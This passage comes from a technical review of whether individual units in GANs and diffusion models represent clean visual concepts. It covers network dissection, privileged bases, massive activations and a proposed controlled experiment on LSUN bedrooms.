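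Units in Stable Diffusion can also overlap heavily between concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports the "Unit Neurons" that respond to each of 40 concepts. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the Jaccard similarity of the two sets reached 0.71, which for sets of 100 units would mean sharing about 83. With that much overlap, deleting one concept's units would likely affect the other concept too. But 0.71 is the extreme, so it doesn't show how mixed a typical unit is.

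In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) use "concept neurons" to mean attention weights, as *Cones* does. They found that the set of selected weights changes during fine-tuning, which matters for removing concepts but not for this comparison.

GAN units can change concept too. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) dissected two GANs that receive a condition along with the random vector. One is conditioned on a class and the other on a cluster of similar pictures. Over 20 conditions, 562 of the 1,024 units in a layer of the class-conditional GAN changed concept, and 663 did in the cluster-conditional GAN. Units for water and sky tended to keep the same concept.

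The best-known clean GAN units come from generators that make only one kind of scene, while most of the evidence for mixed diffusion units comes from text-to-image models that can generate almost anything. This difference in image variety could explain some of the apparent difference between the units, which considerably weakens the case that diffusion models have more mixed units than GANs.

### The case that diffusion units are at least as clean

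Diffusion activations gave better segmentations than GAN-based methods in the few-label tests, and clusters of these activations correspond to parts of a face. If the layers separate parts this well, their individual channels might also respond to specific parts.

Neither result is evidence about individual channels, though, because a segmenter can mix thousands of them. Clustering has the same limitation. The usual method groups vectors by the distances between them, and rotating the vectors doesn't change those distances, so the clusters would be the same even if the rotation had turned every clean channel into a mixture.

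Results on other vision models also suggest that models that segment well don't necessarily have clear features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where a sparse autoencoder feature would be active in a new picture. Across six vision transformers, none of which generates pictures, the correlation between people's success and the models' segmentation scores was −0.54. With only six models, this isn't statistically significant and can't establish a trade-off, but there was no sign that models with better segmentation had clearer features.

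A better argument comes from a study of raw channels in a diffusion model without text input. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a U-Net on ImageNet and examined the 512 channels at the output of its middle block. They averaged each channel's map into one number per picture, then computed its participation ratio over about 50,000 pictures:

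(Σ c_j)² / (n · Σ c_j²)

Here c_j is the channel's average activation in picture j, and n is the number of pictures. The ratio is 0.02 for a channel that is equally active in 1,000 of 50,000 pictures and inactive in the rest, and 1 for a channel that is equally active in all of them.

The channels fell roughly into two groups, those active in most pictures and those that responded to only a small fraction. The pictures that most activated four of the selective channels showed dog faces, a bird on a branch, rectangular lattices and cylindrical objects that filled the frame. So at least some raw diffusion channels look fairly specific, even without an autoencoder.

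A selective channel does not necessarily stand for one concept, because it can respond to two unrelated things if both are rare. Averaging the maps also discards where a channel is active, so the average can't show whether the dog-face channel responds to the face or to the grass behind it. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues clustered pictures by these averages, the pictures in each group shared details and layout, but the groups only partly matched object categories.

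The two studies of raw channels don't contradict each other, because they examined different kinds of channel. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used channels taken directly after a ReLU, whereas Szokalski and Modrzejewski used the output of an attention block, where no such function acts on each channel separately. In the classifiers that Godfrey and colleagues tested, rotating layers without such a function didn't make their channels match concepts any less well. A fair comparison with a GAN therefore has to use the same kind of channel in both networks.

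### Colour in a GAN and a diffusion model

Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024), in *ColorwAI*, came closest to a direct comparison. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, and a diffusion model on the same 12,918 pictures of museum textiles. They labelled 1,000 pictures for each model with one of 19 main colours, and trained linear classifiers to find a direction for each colour. They used the intermediate vector w (512 numbers) for StyleGAN, and the network's input and h-space (about 18,000 numbers here) for the diffusion model.

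The similarities between StyleGAN's colour directions resembled those people perceive between colours, with beige close to yellow and blue close to green. In h-space, the most similar directions were those for a blue and some orange-yellow tones.

Moving along a direction should give the textile the chosen colour. The table shows the success rate in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The researchers attribute the large deviations to differences between colours.

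| How they chose the direction | StyleGAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all the numbers | 24.3 (14) | 25.3 (41) |
| Classifier on the most informative numbers | 28.7 (18) | 19.4 (36) |
| The 40 numbers that deviate most from their average | 20.0 (18) | 24.7 (43) |

The two models' best results are 28.7 and 25.3, which is close to a tie given the spread. The diffusion model's spread is close to what we would see if edits always worked for a quarter of the colours and never for the others, which would give a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 43. The diffusion edits must therefore have been close to all-or-nothing, which fits the researchers' observation that the edits often drifted towards certain colours.

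In the diffusion model, 40 numbers worked about as well as all of them, which would be unexpected if each colour were spread thinly over the whole space. However, when the researchers selected numbers by how much they helped the classifier, they kept around 5,000 per colour, so the two selection methods give very different impressions of how widely each colour is spread.

The study can't settle how the units of diffusion models and GANs compare, because the numbers in w don't each belong to a single channel and have no maps, while each number in h-space is the value of one channel at one position. According to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024), h-space typically has 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, more than 100 times as many as a GAN's latent vector, but only 1,280 units, since each channel is one unit.

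The diffusion model was also edited later in the generation process than StyleGAN. Its edits came at timestep 350, when outlines were already visible, while StyleGAN's came before any of the image had formed. Schaerf and colleagues suggest the later timing is one reason the diffusion edits preserved shapes better, and call for tests with methods such as Asyrp that don't have this restriction.

Colour may also be separated more cleanly in a diffusion system's autoencoder, which compresses the image, than in its denoising network. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one of the four channels in the autoencoder's compressed image carries only colour, and another carries most of the brightness and shape.

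### Why the published counts can't be compared

A GAN channel needs an IoU above 0.05 over all pictures together to get a label, while the autoencoder features of Tinaz and colleagues apparently need one above 0.5 in a single picture, so neither rule is simply stricter than the other.

This example uses two made-up units and 100 pictures. The table unit covers about a third of the table in every picture. The lamp unit matches the lamp well in two pictures. In each, its active area and the lamp have an overlap of 60 pixels and a union of 80. In the other 98, which have no lamps, it is active on 100 pixels of other things.

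| | Table unit | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| IoU over all pictures | 0.34 | 120/9,960 = 0.01 |
| Best IoU in one picture | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Passes 0.05 over all pictures | yes | no |
| Passes 0.5 in one picture | no | yes |

Each unit gets a label under one rule but not the other, so counts from the two rules could rank the networks in either order. The studies also used different images, segmentation networks and activation thresholds. No conversion factor would correct for all these differences.

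Using the same rule for diffusion models and GANs wouldn't be enough either, because the baseline can differ between models. Colin and colleagues re-examined a test in which people see pictures that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then guess which of two new pictures activates it more. People had scored 83% on ResNet-50's units and 80% on those of the transformer ViT-B/32. When the strongly activating pictures were replaced with ones from the middle of the range, which should tell people almost nothing, they still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50's units and 53.6% on the transformer's. Guessing would give 50%. Measured from these new baselines, the transformer did better than ResNet-50, by 27 points to 23.

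Dissection therefore needs a separate baseline for each network. Colin and colleagues also replace single units with sparse autoencoder features, because units often mix concepts, and to a different degree in each model. That makes sense for comparing what models have learned, but comparing the units themselves requires measuring this mixing, which an autoencoder can undo.

Differences within each family also make the comparison harder. In Bau and colleagues' tests, Progressive GAN's units matched over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials after one change to its design, so a single GAN is a poor stand-in for all GANs.

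The evidence doesn't yet show whether GANs or diffusion models have cleaner units. Clean units are better documented in GANs, where researchers have used segmentation masks to label units and then tested them by intervention. This difference in documentation could disappear once someone labels and tests raw diffusion channels in the same way.

### A fair experiment on bedrooms

LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, has a bedroom category that suits both kinds of model. The diffusion model should be unconditional, meaning that it takes no prompt or class, since a prompt could supply object names that the GAN never receives. The experiment could go as follows:

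1. Train a GAN and an unconditional diffusion model on the same bedrooms at 256×256 pixels. Use at least three random starts for each, and report image quality, because earlier GAN studies found more interpretable units in better generators.
2. Generate pictures with the GAN and save its activations. Add noise to the same pictures and run the U-Net on them. Both networks then have activations for exactly the same beds and lamps.
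3. Outline the objects with one segmentation network, and check a few hundred outlines by hand.
4. Take channels that come straight after an activation function in both networks, from layers with 16×16 maps. Draw the same number of channels from each.
5. Choose the layer, timestep and activation thresholds on one set of pictures, and compute the final IoUs on another. Try values both above and below a threshold.
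6. Rotate each layer at random ten times and dissect the mixtures by the same rules.
7. Train a linear probe on each layer, with the same labelled pictures.
8. Switch off the best-matching units for each class while the networks generate new pictures, and measure what disappears.

A drawback of the second step is that the diffusion model wasn't trained on GAN pictures. Repeating the test on pictures the diffusion model generated would show whether this matters. Those pictures may contain more lamps or fewer windows, so this version also needs shuffled masks as a baseline.

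Choosing the layer and timestep on separate pictures is important because a U-Net with ten layers and eight timesteps has 80 combinations to search for clean units, while a GAN with ten layers has only ten, and the best of 80 will look better by luck alone. Searching only the bottleneck would be simpler but could miss the best layer. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) swapped activations between pictures one layer at a time and found that the layers controlling structure, content and surface detail are in different places in different diffusion models.

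Comparing each model's channels with random rotations of them can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose 25% of the diffusion model's channels get a label, as do 22% of their random mixtures, while the GAN's figures are 20% and 6%. The diffusion model has a larger share of labelled channels, but random directions in the same layer do almost as well, trailing by only 3 percentage points. The GAN's channels lead their mixtures by 14 points. Scaling all channels to the same variance before rotating keeps a few very large ones from dominating every mixture.

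The probe's IoU gives a practical ceiling for the score of a single unit. If the best unit for beds has an IoU of 0.4 and the probe, a weighted sum of units, reaches 0.8, the ratio is 0.5. In the toy layer with four classes, this ratio was 1 before the rotation and 0.5 after it. Comparing ratios keeps a network from scoring higher merely because its activations contain more information about beds. Classes for which the probe's IoU is near zero should be left out, since dividing by it would make the ratio meaningless.

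IoU alone doesn't show whether a unit responds to "little else", so the researcher should also report the share of each unit's active pixels that lies on its best class and on the runner-up. The result shouldn't depend on the cut-off for labelling a unit, so it is best to plot the share of labelled units for every cut-off from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Matching the ablations

A GAN uses a channel once per picture, but a diffusion model uses it at every denoising step. Switching off a channel at one late step would be an unfairly weak test, because the layout has already settled by then. The researcher should switch it off at every step and, in a separate test, only at the early steps. A sampler that adds no fresh noise lets the researcher compare the same picture with and without the edit.

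Setting a channel to its average is safer than setting it to zero, because zero may be an unusual value for some channels. The edits also need to be equally disruptive in both networks. One way to do this is to adjust their strength until switching off random units changes the pictures by the same average amount in each network.

The researcher would then switch off the best unit for a class, then the best five, then the best 20, and measure how much of that class disappears and how much everything else changes. A unit controls lamps much more selectively if switching it off removes 30% of the lamp area and 3% of the other objects than if it removes 30% of both. A small effect in the U-Net would be harder to interpret because of its skip connections.

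### What each outcome would mean

| Result on new pictures | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| GAN channels beat their random mixtures by more, come closer to the probe and have more selective effects | Diffusion units are more mixed |
| Diffusion channels do as well or better on all three measures, in nearly every pair of models | Diffusion units are at least as clean |
| The order changes with the cut-off, layer, timestep or random start | There is no general ranking |
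| Channels do no better than random mixtures in either network | Single units are the wrong thing to compare in these layers |

To show that units in diffusion models and GANs are equally clean, the experiment would need to rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researcher should set that threshold in advance, say at five percentage points. Failing to find a significant difference with three models of each kind wouldn't be enough.

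Matching and control could also favour different networks. Diffusion channels might outline objects more cleanly because the U-Net has to recognise what is in a noisy picture, while GAN channels might have more selective effects because everything in the picture comes from them. The better network would then depend on whether the goal is to find a ready-made bed detector, which requires good matches, or to remove beds, which requires clean ablations.

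## Finding out why the two might differ

If the bedroom experiment found cleaner units in one kind of network, it wouldn't show why, because a GAN generator and a diffusion U-Net differ in design and task, and usually in training data and prompts. Five explanations look plausible. Experiments on other networks have established some of the mechanisms behind them, but it is still conjecture that any of the five explains a difference between GANs and diffusion models.

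An experiment can test each possible reason by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring how the channels' lead changes. The lead is the share of single channels that match a concept minus the share of random mixtures of channels that do.

### Two changes to GAN training

*GAN Dissection* provides the most direct evidence that training choices change unit counts. It compared three Progressive GANs: a baseline, one with minibatch statistics, and one with both minibatch statistics and pixel normalisation. Minibatch statistics give the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which helps it catch a generator that keeps making similar pictures. Adding them led units to match over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials. Pixel normalisation rescales the activation vector at each position to a fixed length. Adding it led 19% more units to match a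 class.

Only the discriminator uses minibatch statistics, so the generator had the same layers with and without them. The 40% rise must therefore come from what the generator learned, plausibly because a generator pushed to make more varied pictures has to represent more kinds of things.

These figures come from one trained model per design, and picture quality rose along with the counts. They don't show whether the design changes affected the units directly or only by improving the generator. The figures are also only counts of matches, so they don't show whether the units became less mixed.

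### Which operations favour channels

Single channels are special only if some part of the network acts on them differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with word embeddings. If we multiply the embeddings by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model computes the same outputs from different coordinates, so we have no reason to expect a concept to lie along a coordinate axis.

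An activation function that works on each channel separately removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, which is why they form a privileged basis.

Multiplying each channel by its own factor also depends on the axes, but convolutions, sums and attention don't, because the weights can compensate for any rotation of the channels. The table compares StyleGAN2 with a typical diffusion U-Net.

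| Operation | Favours channels? | StyleGAN2 generator | Diffusion U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function on each channel | Yes | After most convolutions | Before most convolutions, and inside MLP layers |
| Separate scale for each channel | Yes | Computed from the random vector | Learned in normalisation layers, and in some models adjusted by the timestep |
| Convolution or other linear mixing | No | Throughout | Throughout |
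| Residual sum | No | Only where it adds up colour outputs | Around most blocks |
| Attention | No | None | Mostly at lower resolutions |

Both networks have operations that favour channels, so the architectural explanation must depend on how much these operations matter in each. In StyleGAN2, the random vector controls the picture largely through one scaling value per channel. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why StyleSpace is less entangled than the intermediate space W, since changing one number in W changes the scaling values of a whole layer, while changing one number in StyleSpace changes one channel. In a U-Net, most of the content arrives through the input and the skip connections instead. Inside Stable Diffusion's transformer modules, the layers also read the residual sum through linear maps, so there is less reason to expect its channels to be meaningful.

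Giving each channel its own scale isn't enough to make its effect local, though. StyleGAN2 has another 3,040 scaling values for converting features to colour, and Wu and colleagues found that none of them acts on a particular region.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) showed that an activation function can cause activations to line up with its axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their input, on digits and small photographs, using activation functions that worked along directions other than the channels. One layer had 24 channels, and its tanh function worked along 48 directions. After training, the activations clustered around some of these directions and not around the channels. Bird left out normalisation and used ordinary gradient descent with momentum to keep other parts of training from favouring particular directions.

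This establishes the mechanism in small autoencoders. Bird notes that clustering over a whole dataset suggests, but doesn't prove, that single directions carry single concepts. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) adds that the choice of axes matters, but networks don't need one particular set to reach the same accuracy.

The optimiser can also favour particular channels. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a language model whose layers read and write a residual sum through linear maps. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels sometimes took extreme values, although by the argument above no channel should have been special.

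Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. A vector with no favoured axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Changing the normalisation so that it no longer depended on the axes didn't remove the effect. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately.

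*adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up, describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. GANs and diffusion models are both commonly trained with Adam, so Adam could favour channels in both without explaining a difference between them.

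Normalisation is harder to fit into the architectural explanation, because whether a normalisation layer favours channels is a poor guide to its effect on unit counts. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation significantly reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet, although it gives each channel its own scale and so might be expected to increase the number. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalisation evens out the channels' scales, which lets training rotate the axes more easily. Pixel normalisation works the same along any axes, but the GAN that used it had more matching units.

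Researchers could adapt Bird's method to test whether the activation functions and channel scales in a diffusion U-Net determine which directions match concepts. They would replace each activation function σ(x) with Rᵀσ(Rx), where R is a fixed random rotation, and apply the channel scales along the same rotated axes. If these operations determine the directions, the rows of R should match concepts better than the channels do.

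That would still not explain a difference from GANs. To investigate that difference, the researcher could train the U-Net's decoder, without skip connections, as a GAN generator. If architecture explains the difference, the retrained decoder's lead should stay close to the original U-Net's. If the lead moves to StyleGAN2's level instead, the task is the better explanation.

### Building a layout or reading it from the input

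A GAN generator has to build the whole layout from a short random vector, and units that each produce one kind of object would be a convenient way to do this. At a low noise level, a denoiser receives a picture in which an object such as a bed is already visible, so it can carry the bed's edges through skip connections without any unit that represents beds.

The task a network is trained on can affect its units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet and similar networks on many tasks. Training on scene classification produced units for the largest number of distinct concepts. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting sounds, had many texture units but relatively few object units. One that learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colours, which were missing from its input. Denoising was not among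 the tasks, so it is still conjecture that denoising produces fewer clean units than generating from a vector.

Nor does a short input vector guarantee clean units, since the living-room GAN's first layer had almost none that matched objects.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024) tests whether a small diffusion model separates two independent factors. Each 32×32 training picture showed one blurred spot, and the model received the spot's horizontal and vertical position as a label. If each position can take K values, a model that learned the two positions separately could need only about 2K examples, while one that learned every combination would need about K². With 32 values, that is 64 examples compared with 1,024.

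The activations went through three phases during training. At first they had no clear structure, and the model produced no spot, several spots or a misplaced one. Then they formed a roughly two-dimensional but disordered surface, and the model usually produced one spot in the wrong place. Finally the surface became ordered by position, and the spots appeared at the positions given in the labels.

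To test whether the model learned horizontal and vertical positions separately, Liang and colleagues spaced the training positions ten times more finely in the horizontal direction than in the vertical. If it did, it should have learned horizontal positions sooner. Instead, its activations came to encode both at closely linked rates, and the model was generally more accurate vertically, where the training positions were farther apart.

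This suggests that the model didn't fully separate the factors, but learning rates are indirect evidence. The study reduced the activations to three dimensions before analysing them, so it didn't examine single channels. It also didn't include a GAN for comparison. Training a small GAN on the same spots and dissecting both models would provide that comparison and take little compute.

A first test on a larger model is to vary the noise level. Close to pure noise, a U-Net has to build most of the layout itself, much as a GAN does. If building the layout produces clean units, the channels' lead should be larger at high noise, after allowing for how much a linear probe can read there. This test is weak because the U-Net uses the same weights at every noise level. Stronger tests would be to train one U-Net only at high noise and another only at low noise, or to compare U-Nets with and without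 skip connections. If neither change affects the lead, the explanation is probably wrong.

### One kind of scene or the whole web

Text-to-image models learn from more varied pictures, so they might have to represent more concepts than they have channels. A GAN with 512 channels and 28 bedroom classes has about 18 channels per class. If a web-scale model had 1,280 channels and 5,000 concepts, it would have about four concepts per channel, which could lead it to represent them in superposition.

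The evidence from classifiers is mixed. Bau and colleagues found more distinct concepts in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet, whose pictures usually centre on one object. More variety within pictures can therefore raise the number of matched concepts, but that number doesn't measure how much each unit mixes concepts.

They also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, and the wider layer matched more distinct concepts. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added little. This could mean that 256 channels were too few and 768 were enough, but the wide version also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width wasn't the only change.

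To test the crowding explanation, a researcher could train the same diffusion model on bedrooms alone, on ten kinds of scene, and on web pictures, with the same number of pictures and training steps each time. The researcher would then label the units of all three models using the same bedroom photographs. If crowding is the cause, channels should become less selective as the training pictures become more varied, and more selective again in a wider network. It would count against the explanation if the bedroom-only model's channels were as mixed as those of the model trained on web pictures. If training data explain the difference between diffusion models and GANs, a GAN trained on the same three collections should show the same trend.

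### What captions might add

Text-to-image models receive object names in their prompts, unlike the unconditional GANs in the classic studies. These names might make channels cleaner by teaching the network to separate a dog from a cat. They might also make channels more mixed, because the prompt can supply the distinction at every step and the channels don't have to encode it alone. There is no good evidence from single units for either effect.

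How a model receives a condition can affect how well it combines objects. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained diffusion models on synthetic pictures of one to three simple objects, then tested them on generating more than three. Three of the models had the same architecture and training pictures and differed only in how they received the objects' locations. A fourth model in the table has a modified architecture.

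| Location information | Most objects the model could place |
|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 3 |
| Grid marking one random object | 2 |
| Same, with local dependencies built in | 9 |

"Local dependencies" means that the prediction at a pixel depends only on some of the other pixels and on the relevant parts of the condition, such as nearby locations. The successful grid model had learned this by itself. Building it into a failing model raised the limit from two objects to nine, which is strong evidence that locality helps these models combine objects. But the models were conditioned on locations instead of captions, and the experiment didn't measure units.

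Bradley also looked for separate concepts in SDXL with 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt, Bradley measured how the activations differed from those without a prompt. These differences had cosine similarities of 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The ratio of the two was 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.42 for pixels, so the activations separated the categories only a little better. The separation was clearest near the bottleneck and at high noise. Because rotating the activations doesn't change their cosine similarities, these similarities can't show whether the concepts line up with channels.

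Diffusion transformers can receive conditions in a way that resembles StyleGAN. Many use adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN), which computes

AdaLN(h | c) = γ(c) · (h − μ)/σ + β(c)

Here h is an activation vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and c is a vector that encodes the timestep and the condition. The scales γ(c) and shifts β(c) have one value per channel. So c plays a role like W in StyleGAN, and γ(c) plays a role like StyleSpace.

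Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* that only about 10 to 20 of the 1,152 numbers in c were large in models conditioned on ImageNet classes. In one model, setting the 448 smallest to zero at every step left the Fréchet Inception Distance at 7.2, while removing the eight largest raised it to 524. Removing 762 numbers raised the distance to 9.2 and cut the Inception Score, another measure of picture quality, from 176 to 125, though the researchers describe this removal as largely harmless.

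Even if a few numbers in c dominate, they may not correspond to a few cleanly separated channels, because a linear map can spread each number across all the scales. Researchers could make a closer comparison with GANs by repeating the StyleSpace analysis on γ(c), changing one scale at a time and recording which region of the picture changes.

The simplest test of the caption explanation is to train the same U-Net twice on the same pictures, once with captions and once without, then dissect both with no prompt. If their leads over the GAN differ by less than a margin set in advance, captions are unlikely to explain much of the lead.

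### One set of channels for every noise level

A diffusion model uses the same channels at every noise level, so a channel might represent a bed's outline at one timestep and fabric texture at another. This is conjecture, but it fits Szokalski and Modrzejewski's channel 1214, which gave butterfly shapes at only one of three timesteps. If it is right, a channel's label will often change with the timestep, and models trained on narrow ranges of noise will have channels that mix fewer concepts. If those models' channels are just as mixed at matched noise levels, sharing channels across timesteps isn't the cause.

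### Channels with enormous values

The few channels with very large activations that can spoil a probe on a diffusion transformer can also distort a comparison of single units. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* calls an activation massive if it is roughly 100 times the median in its feature map. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has massive activations in channel 676, and Flux has them in channels 154 and 1446. In these channels, the activations are large at every position. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, doesn't show this pattern.

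Channels with massive activations line up with peaks in the factors that AdaLN uses to scale each block's output before the residual sum. This fits the idea that per-channel scaling makes some channels special, but a special channel doesn't necessarily represent an object. In *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the massive values in Stable Diffusion 3 stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise level fell. So they depend much more on the timestep than on the text.

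Researchers disagree about what these channels do. When Gan and colleagues set them to zero in a single layer, the pictures kept their objects and layout but lost fine detail. The altered pictures won 2.8% of comparisons on one measure of visual quality, but 51.2% on a measure of how well they matched the prompt.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, instead found that these channels carry much of the picture's meaning. When they set the channels with the largest average values to zero at every layer and timestep in five models, image quality and agreement with the prompt collapsed. They also used only 12 of these channels in FLUX.2-klein to divide image positions into two clusters. At the best layer, the resulting masks had an mIoU of about 0.5 with outlines of the main subject, compared with about 0.2 for masks made from the 12 channels with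 the smallest averages.

The two results may differ because removing channels from every layer is a much harsher edit than removing them from one. The groups of channels may also differ. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest channel averages −44.5, the second 2.0 and the tenth only −0.18. If FLUX.2-klein is similar, most of its 12 channels are ordinary, and the masks may depend mainly on those.

Both studies also have a problem with their controls. Channel 676 varies across positions with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so setting it to zero changes it by about 90 times its normal variation, while zeroing a channel already close to zero changes very little. The damage may therefore show only that later layers rely on a large constant. Setting each channel to its average instead would remove its variation but keep the constant, which would test whether the variation matters.

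Turri and colleagues have better evidence from copying the channels' values from one generation into another with a different prompt. The new picture became more like what the source prompt described, and the copied values were ones the model normally produces. However, they copied values from the text tokens as well as the image positions, so the result doesn't show what the channels carry at the image positions alone.

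A massive channel can still have a useful activation map, because small variations around −44.5 could trace an object's outline. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers* infers from the low variation across positions that these channels hold little local information. In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found meaningful spatial patterns in massive channels, and they add the normalised maps back when they extract features.

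Dissection can handle such a channel if it chooses a threshold for each channel separately. A fixed threshold of zero would put every position of channel 676 on the same side. The channel is a bigger problem for methods that compare whole vectors. Suppose two positions both have −44.5 in this channel, and their remaining values form perpendicular vectors of length 20. Their cosine similarity is 0.83 (44.5²/(44.5² + 20²)), although it would be zero without this channel.

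Rescaling each channel's variance, as suggested for random rotations, does not remove this shared constant, so anyone clustering positions should first subtract each channel's average. Repeating the comparison without the massive channels would show whether one or two of them account for the result.
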